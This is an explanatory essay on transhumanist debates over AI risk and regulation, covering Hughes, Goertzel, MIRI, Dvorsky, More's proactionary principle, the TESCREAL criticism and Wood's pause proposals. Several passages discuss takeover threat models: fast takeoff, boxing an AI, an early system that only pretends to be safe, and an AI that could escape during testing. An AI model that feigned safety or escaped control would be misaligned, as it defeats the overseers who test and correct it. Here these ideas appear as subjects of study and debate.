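Hughes wanted public institutions to take on much of the work. His example was the Storm worm, a malicious program then spreading across the internet. By his figures it had taken over as many as two million machines, and when researchers examined it, it flooded their computers with traffic. (Bailey reported the number of machines as 50 million, perhaps confusing it with the 56 million infected messages Hughes mentioned.) Hughes proposed that governments and security firms build on the networks that already tracked computer viruses and develop detectors and countermeasures for self-willed software, whether it evolved by accident or someone released it. He had looked for security experts discussing such threats and found very few.

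He also wanted international agreements. One precedent was the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which, by his account, about 40 countries restricted trade in cryptographic software, expert systems and supercomputers. Another was the Human Genome Project, which set aside 5% of its funding to study the ethical, legal and social implications of its work.

Cognitive enhancement was meant to keep humans competitive with machines and in charge of them. Hughes included moral enhancement in this. When some singularitarians told him that code was "pure" while people had evolved selfish drives, he replied that people might be purified too.

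The talk's economic proposal was a social wage, an income for everyone drawn from what robots produce. He thought the market would not create enough new jobs once machines had automated both physical and intellectual labor, and he cited the writer Marshall Brain's estimate of 50% unemployment by 2050. He also thought people might turn on the robots if they did not share in the gains.

Machine minds would receive rights and duties. Those able to understand and obey the obligations of a democratic society could own property and vote. Hughes doubted that humans should force such minds to always put human interests first. With Friendly AI, however, the Singularity Institute hoped to create a mind that preferred to be friendly. This avoids coercion but raises the separate question of whether anyone should choose another mind's preferences.

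Finally, a machine mind would need a license to use any power as dangerous as a car. Perhaps only governments should own an AI as destructive as a nuclear weapon, and perhaps some kinds of AI should be illegal. Bailey, writing for a libertarian magazine, objected that governments can themselves be "not-so-smart superhuman psychopaths" and that other dangerous people would build AI in secret. He concluded that everyone should hope the Singularity Institute built a friendly AI first.

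### If takeoff were fast

Hughes anticipated the main objection to this. He said Singularitarians would roll their eyes and tell him that AIs were going to "bootstrap themselves into godhood in 3.5 seconds". He answered, "Well, okay, maybe", and said that people would then have to discuss how to prevent it, but he did not suggest a way to do so.

Most of Hughes's program needs time. Enhancing human brains would take years even if the methods existed, and would be little use against a machine that improved in days. Detectors could catch crude rogue software, but an alarm that went off after takeoff had begun would come too late. Hughes himself pointed out that the police would need AI of their own, perhaps as powerful as the AI they hunted, and he compared controlling it to controlling an elephant on a battlefield. The social wage and machine rights address problems that arise only if people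 survive.

Licenses and bans, by contrast, take effect before takeoff, so a regulator who stops a company from building a dangerous machine does not have to act faster than the machine. Yudkowsky and colleagues doubted that a restrictive global treaty would hold, given how much everyone stood to gain by breaking it. Their own plan, Friendly AI, is vulnerable to the same temptation, because one careful team does not stop a careless one. Muehlhauser made this point in the io9 interview about "boxing", or isolating an AI from the internet, when he said that even if the leading project boxes its AI, the next five may not. Friendly AI avoids the difficulty only if the careful team finishes first and its AI can then protect people from the others.

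The two programs are therefore more compatible than the argument between their supporters suggests. Regulation could provide more time, but regulators would still need to know what makes a system safe, which the Singularity Institute was trying to work out. Its 2010 paper also called for research on international cooperation and on avoiding an AI arms race.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The Singularity Institute helped fund Goertzel's open-source project OpenCog in 2008, and for a while he held the title of director of research there, though he directed only OpenCog. The project aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence like a person's. After readers of his blog told him that building AGI without a proof of its safety amounted to killing everyone, he replied on October 29, 2010. The IEET republished the reply, Goertzel (2010), *The Singularity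 Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who developed advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel said that he had never found a clear argument for it, so he constructed one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon diverge into something with little respect for them.
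3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff (another name for a fast one) is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from a design that is not provably friendly would very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from the premises. He found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible" but was not convinced of it, because great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other minds. He doubted that human values were fragile, because they had changed and taken many forms over the centuries. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected the approach to that level to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff from a friendly-looking but unproven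 design was to turn out well or badly. He worried more about malicious people using early AGI.

Ben Goertzel's argument about values is weak. Human values have survived a great deal of change, but always in human brains, and a machine might lack whatever kept them recognizable. He was more persuasive when he argued that nobody can define "safety" or "friendliness" precisely enough to prove a theorem about it, and that any proof about a physical machine depends on physics that scientists may later revise. He also suspected that an AGI running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. His own design for a nearly provable system, GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to build.

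Yudkowsky and colleagues sought strong guarantees about what an AI was trying to do, not proof of what would happen in the world. An engineer who inspects the chess computer Deep Blue cannot tell whether it will beat Garry Kasparov, but may be able to tell that it searches for winning positions. This answers the objection that no proof covers every surprise, but it does not solve the problem of defining the goal. Their claim was also more cautious than the Scary Idea. They warned that a broad range of designs "could" cause extinction, but did not call this nearly certain. Goertzel's essay is a better reply to the commenters on his blog than to the paper.

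Goertzel proposed that researchers build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory helpers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would guard against dangerous technology.

Dvorsky later interviewed Goertzel alongside Louie Helm, deputy director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the renamed Singularity Institute. In the article, carried by Gizmodo Australia, Goertzel asked whether the cavemen who invented language had waited for a formal theory of it. Helm replied that researchers understood too little to engineer a solution and first had to turn vague philosophical questions into mathematics precise enough to be wrong. MIRI also distrusted experiments because an early system might only pretend to be safe, and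 a fast takeoff might leave no time to apply what researchers had learned.

The comparison with cavemen is inconclusive, because a tribe that misjudged the effects of language could survive and try again. The choice between experiment and theory depends on whether there will be a long period in which AIs are advanced enough for researchers to learn from but still weak enough to correct. If there is, as Goertzel expected, experiments are more useful than theory about machines nobody has seen. Developers have taken something closer to his approach, building general-purpose models first and then testing how they behave. The tests have produced evidence about those models, but they cannot show that a much more capable one would behave the same way.

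Goertzel returned to the subject in 2015 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the IEET publishes. This time he argued that the danger comes from one kind of design, a machine that maximizes a reward, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had mistaken it for a danger of AI in general. He preferred to see intelligence as open-ended, a process in which a mind keeps reorganizing itself along with its surroundings. But the Singularity Institute had argued that many kinds of AI would tend toward maximizing some goal, so open-ended systems might not stay open-ended. Even if they did, a mind with no fixed goal would not necessarily be safe for people, because its concern for them would not be fixed either.

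In the same paper he accused both men of presenting merely possible worst cases as likely. He also complained of elitism, because they were willing to leave advanced AI to a small group working in secret or with government approval. That complaint also applies to Hughes, who had suggested in 2007 that only governments should own the most powerful systems.

### Dvorsky's place in the exchange

Dvorsky was friendlier to the Singularity Institute than either critic. *There's More to Singularity Studies Than Kurzweil* (Dvorsky, 2010), a post from his blog Sentient Developments that the IEET carried on August 27, 2010, was written during a public quarrel between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers. Dvorsky complained that people who disliked Kurzweil were dismissing the whole subject. He called this "potentially dangerous" because research on the Singularity might prove crucial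 to a survivable future. Kurzweil treated the Singularity as the accelerating growth of all technology, but Dvorsky preferred to define it as an intelligence explosion, the sense that mattered most to the Singularity Institute.

He then listed nine other thinkers worth reading, all of whom he considered "credible". They included Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whom he described as working toward survivable Singularities, and he named Goertzel among further suggestions. Dvorsky did not necessarily endorse everyone on the list, and he ended by allowing that they might all be wrong, but the post shows that the Singularity Institute had a sympathetic reader at the IEET two months before Goertzel's essay. Dvorsky's post was the 21st most viewed of more than 600 that the IEET published that year. No other post from his blog about the Singularity Institute is readily available.

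His interview with Muehlhauser probably dates from around January 2014, since it treats the film *Her*, released in December 2013, as new and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as forthcoming. Muehlhauser told io9 that takeoff might be fast partly because of a "computing overhang", the glut of cheap hardware that the 2010 paper had described, and that AIs could then soon outnumber people. Like Armstrong and McIntyre in Dvorsky's 2016 article, he held that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system built to raise Shell's share price or make paperclips would only get better at that task as it became smarter. He favored giving an AI a process for learning what its values should be. He did not want to give it today's values any more than those of the ancient Greeks.

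These are Muehlhauser's views, and Dvorsky's questions do not show that he shared them. In his own introduction, Dvorsky wrote only that a vastly more powerful AI would emerge one day and that "we'll no longer be in charge". He went further in the article with Helm and Goertzel, writing in his own voice that the margin for error would be "exceedingly small", which is close to the Singularity Institute's position and far from Goertzel's. But he understood the dispute over how to make AI safe less well than the danger, since he described the two men as "on the same page" when one wanted theory first and the other experiments.

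Dvorsky did not share the Singularity Institute's early hope of a solution. In his 2014 debate with Naam, he called the challenges of building a safe "seed AI" "monumental" and took "great exception" to the charge of faith made in *Popular Science*, a blunter version of what Hughes had said in 2007. In an article on self-improving machines, also carried by Gizmodo Australia, he called the challenge of safe AI "monumental — if not intractable". He most feared a war between rival AIs, with humanity as collateral damage. One friendly machine could prevent that only if it was also strong enough to stop the others from fighting.

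## The dispute with libertarian transhumanists over regulation and equality

Someone would have to enforce the worldwide ban on near-superintelligent AI that Dvorsky suggested in 2021. Transhumanists have argued since the 1990s about whether anyone should hold that kind of power, and about who should benefit from the technologies people build. Extropians and technoprogressives have usually disagreed on both questions.

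### Max More's changing principles

More published his principles in numbered versions, which show how his politics changed. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) lists "Spontaneous Order" as one of five principles, meaning order that arises without a planner, as prices do in a market. More argued that prices carry more information than any group of experts could gather. He rejected coercion even for the good of the whole, and he listed democracy with feudalism and authoritarianism among the systems people were leaving behind. He expected autonomous agents to share power and coordinate through trade instead. His reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*.

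More was soon unhappy with the heading, and in September 1996 he told the extropians' mailing list that he would replace it with "Self-Ownership", which still covered free markets. Two years later a correspondent objected that ownership is a political concept. More largely agreed and thought of dropping that name too. In October 1998 he announced that "Open Society" had replaced "Spontaneous Order".

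The text changed along with the title. In 1996 More had credited "the market price system" with encouraging conservation, but in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) he credited "an effective economic system". He now wrote that extropians did not treat any particular laws or economic structures as ultimate ends, and that they could pursue their goals in many kinds of open society, though not in a theocracy or a totalitarian state. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) went further and stated that the principles specified no policies. Cordeiro later reprinted that version in *The Principles of Extropy*, where the heading is "Open Society — Information and Democracy".

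A social democrat could therefore accept most of the 2003 principles but not those of 1996. More himself did not become one. In 2003 he was still "leery of coercive political solutions" and opposed central control by self-proclaimed experts.

### The proactionary principle

More applied these ideas to dangerous technology in the proactionary principle, which came out of a 2004 Extropy Institute summit. He wanted it to replace the precautionary principle, which calls for protective measures against a possible harm even before scientists have established cause and effect. The strong version that More quoted puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity. *The Proactionary Principle* moves that burden to those who want to restrict the activity.

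He argued that regulators who imagine the worst case for a new technology, and assume that forgoing it does no harm, will nearly always restrict it. Restrictions can also kill people, for instance by keeping them poor. He thought a strict precautionary rule would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. He preferred to let people learn by acting and to deal with harm through compensation and repair, as common law does when it holds people liable for injuries they cause.

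Max More still allowed restrictions when the possible harm had both significant probability and severity, and he gave irreversible effects priority over temporary ones. The revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), adds that decision makers should consider the interests of everyone affected and revisit their decisions later.

On who should make decisions, More suggested industry standards, self-regulation and public scorecards in an article for a Terasem journal. He feared that a global regulator would impose the most restrictive policies on everybody. But self-regulation is least reliable when a firm takes the profit and other people bear the risk. He also wrote much less about sharing the benefits of technology than about the freedom to create them. He expected technology to remove limits on resources but did not promise anyone a share.

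### The technoprogressive answer

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes agreed with the extropians that adults should be free to alter their own bodies and minds. Unlike them, he argued that this freedom requires democratic governments to make enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone, because otherwise the rich could turn early access into a lasting advantage.

Technoprogressives restated this position in a 2014 declaration in Paris, which Hughes reprinted in the IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*. They wanted technologies to be "well-regulated and made universally accessible", and they wanted everyone to have a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education. In the accompanying essay, written after the November 2024 US election, Hughes calls for experiments with public ownership of the most powerful AI models.

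He also wants governments to loosen the rules on enhancement and longevity treatments, and he blames regulation for California's failure to build high-speed rail. He and More therefore want similar things on medicine. They differ most over whether the public should control technologies that give their owners power over other people.

The critic Dale Carrico, who had defended a form of basic income on a panel with Hughes in 2005, doubted that many transhumanists shared Hughes's politics. Carrico (2009) wrote in *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* that only a "vanishingly small minority" of them advocated a basic income. This is a hostile critic's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that the IEET's program represents transhumanists in general.

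### Dvorsky's political essays

Dvorsky wrote less than Hughes about institutions. In 2003 the online magazine Betterhumans ran his column "Technophiles and Greens of the World, Unite!" The title adapts a Marxist slogan to propose an alliance between technology enthusiasts and environmentalists. Max More, by contrast, had blamed environmental activists for much of what was wrong with the precautionary principle.

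Dvorsky's *Better Living through Transhumanism* (2008) was mainly about how transhumanists live, including his own vegetarianism and Buddhist meditation. His only substantive political remark was that it would be a "travesty" to miss the benefits of technology "because of sweeping bans or preventable catastrophes". He feared both too much restriction and too little, but he did not say who should decide how much restriction was right. He mentioned a guaranteed income only as something automation might make necessary.

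Dvorsky (2009) warned in *Risks posed by political extremism*, a talk the IEET published that March, that the threat of catastrophe could itself destroy democracy. Politicians might lose faith in moderate remedies, and a frightened public might welcome a strong leader who suspended elections, banned protest and arrested people illegally. He considered totalitarianism an existential risk in its own right. But he also criticized "do-nothingism" and accused corporations of spreading disinformation: "For their own selfish interests they will see the world burn." He pointed to a better precedent in the democracies that had built welfare states in the 20th century while others turned to fascism or communism.

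This talk is the best evidence that Dvorsky shared the technoprogressive outlook in his own right. It also raises a problem for his later proposal of a worldwide ban on advanced AI, which would need large-scale surveillance and enforcement, the kind of control he had warned about. He does not appear to have explained how a government could enforce such a ban and remain democratic.

### A firm with a dangerous AI

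Suppose that a firm is about to train an AI that might prove impossible to control, and that nobody knows how likely this is. (The case is an illustration and comes from neither More nor Hughes.)

Under the proactionary principle, critics would have to show that the danger is both severe and reasonably probable. Severity is easy to show, but probability is much harder because nobody has built such a machine before, and More wanted known threats dealt with before hypothetical ones. The critics could reply that he also gave priority to irreversible harm, and that everyone alive would be affected. But he never defined a "significant" probability, so when evidence is thin, the critics cannot meet the burden of proof and the firm goes ahead.

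Technoprogressives would require a firm building a superintelligence to get a license from a public body, in line with Hughes's 2007 proposal. They would also tax the firm's profits or put the system under public control. Dvorsky's ban would stop the project. He has no readily available statement on licenses or on who should own a superintelligence.

More's position is most convincing when people experiment on themselves, because someone who takes an untested drug bears most of the risk. But a firm building a superintelligent AI imposes its risk on people who never agreed to it, and nobody can collect compensation after an extinction. The technoprogressive answer also has weaknesses. The government might want the AI for its armed forces, or might misjudge the danger as badly as the firm does, and its licensing rules would not bind firms in other countries.

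More and David Wood, now an IEET board member, argued over much the same problem in 2023, when Wood replied to More's article on AI risk in a blog post, *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023). According to Wood, More borrowed a list of eight conditions that must all hold before AI can cause a catastrophe, such as the AI being uncontrollable, deceptive, self-improving and unique. Multiplying the eight probabilities gives a small number, about 0.4% if each is 50%. Wood objected that there are many separate routes to catastrophe, including hacking, design flaws and unforeseen interactions between AIs, so their probabilities add up.

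Multiplication applies to the steps within a scenario, and addition applies, roughly, to the scenarios themselves. The disagreement is over whether every item on the list is necessary. At least one, the requirement that a dangerous AI be unique, is not, because the war between rival AIs that Dvorsky feared would require several of them.

Wood also separated "harm" from "ruin". He was content to let people learn from their mistakes, as More recommended, when a failure would be local, but he wanted much more care beforehand when it could be global. More still disagrees. At a Humanity+ event, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he argued that excessive caution has existential consequences of its own. Delay can do harm, since people may die waiting for treatments that AI could have found, but a government can end a delay, whereas extinction is irreversible.

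### The struggle over Humanity+

The factions also competed for control of Humanity+, the former World Transhumanist Association. In the journal *Zygon*, Hughes distinguished the association's liberal democratic current from extropian libertarians, singularitarians, religious transhumanists and technoprogressives. According to Hughes, libertarians and singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the association's board and replace the left with allies such as Patri Friedman. Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, ran the Seasteading Institute, which promotes new communities at sea.

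This is one participant's account, and the known facts support only part of it. Friedman did join the board. But the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) shows that in January members also elected Dvorsky and Mike Latorra, Hughes's partners in the Cyborg Buddha project, along with Goertzel, Sonia Arrison and Todd Huffman. If there was a takeover, it was incomplete at that point. Hughes had already reduced his own role by resigning as executive director in 2006, mainly to put more effort into the IEET, according to the blog post *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006).

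Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who co-founded PayPal, was by then funding several related projects. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Libertarians Diss Democracy* reports that he gave $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which works against aging, and $500,000 to Friedman's institute. In a 2009 essay that set off an argument among futurists, Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible", as quoted in io9's *Are Libertarian Futurists Stuck in the Nineteenth Century?* His gifts gave libertarian projects resources that the IEET could not match, but they do not show that he had any part in the Humanity+ election.

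Libertarian accounts of the election are hard to find, but libertarians have defended their general position. Reason's *Transhumanism and Libertarianism Are Entirely Compatible* discusses a claim by the writer Zoltan Istvan that radical science will flourish once government leaves it alone. Dvorsky, who sat on the disputed board, does not seem to have published an account of the election either, so there is no basis for assuming that he agreed with Hughes's.

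### The TESCREAL criticism

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, think these divisions matter less than what the factions have in common. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), their paper, groups transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism with four others. Roughly, cosmism is a program for spreading minds through the universe, rationalism is the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning, effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism is the view that the far future should be a priority.

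Gebru and Torres traced the ideals behind the race to build AGI to 20th-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argued that talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps AI companies concentrate power and avoid accountability. They also argued on engineering grounds that testers can check a system built for a defined task against that task, but nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. They concluded that researchers should build systems with defined purposes, which would rule out the hypothetical firm's project, whoever owned it.

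Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to earlier versions of this criticism in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that the TESCREAL label turns separate and often opposed groups into something like a conspiracy and leaves out a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology.

The quarrels over democracy, basic income and the ownership of AI support them on the first point, because people who disagree about these things do not share a political program. But movements can have common origins, donors and members without conspiring, and in 2009 Friedman, Goertzel and Dvorsky all sat on the same board. The claim about eugenics is harder to apply to Hughes, who defends individual reproductive choice, than to the movement's early history. The existence of left-wing transhumanists also does not answer the argument about testing, which would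 apply equally to a publicly owned AI. No statement by Dvorsky on the TESCREAL debate is readily available.

### Wood on the owners of AI

Wood has since combined the fear of uncontrollable AI with the older technoprogressive concern about inequality, in recent posts on his own blog that are not IEET policy. In his notes *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), he argued that people face two losses of control. First, once AGI can do almost every job better than humans, most people will have no economic value and will depend on the few who own the systems. Later, a superintelligence could take the important decisions away from everyone, including the owners.

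Wood rejected the same two reassurances about owners and AIs. The first is that rivals will keep each other in check, but he expected them to fear attack and be tempted to strike first. The second is that moral education will make owners generous, or that careful programming will do the same for AIs. He replied that the pressure to survive can override good intentions, so owners could neglect everyone else without being bad people.

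The comparison is imperfect, because today's owners still need workers, customers and the protection of the law, and governments can tax them. Wood argues that AGI could remove much of this leverage, so governments should act while they still have it. In August 2025 he called for a global pause on any AI that might lead to self-improving AGI. He put the chance of such a pause at about two in three, although a commenter put it at one in a hundred.

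In *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026), Wood proposed that developers should have to provide stronger evidence of safety as the possible catastrophe grows. He rejected both "move fast and break things" and "ban anything uncertain". For AI that could escape during a test, developers would have to provide the evidence at the design stage. He set a similarly high burden of proof for any arrangement that concentrates power almost irreversibly, which would apply to both government and private monopolies on AI. This leaves room for More's trial and error wherever mistakes are survivable. But somebody still has to judge how large the possible catastrophe is, and Wood acknowledged that politicians, experts and markets have all lost much of the public's trust.
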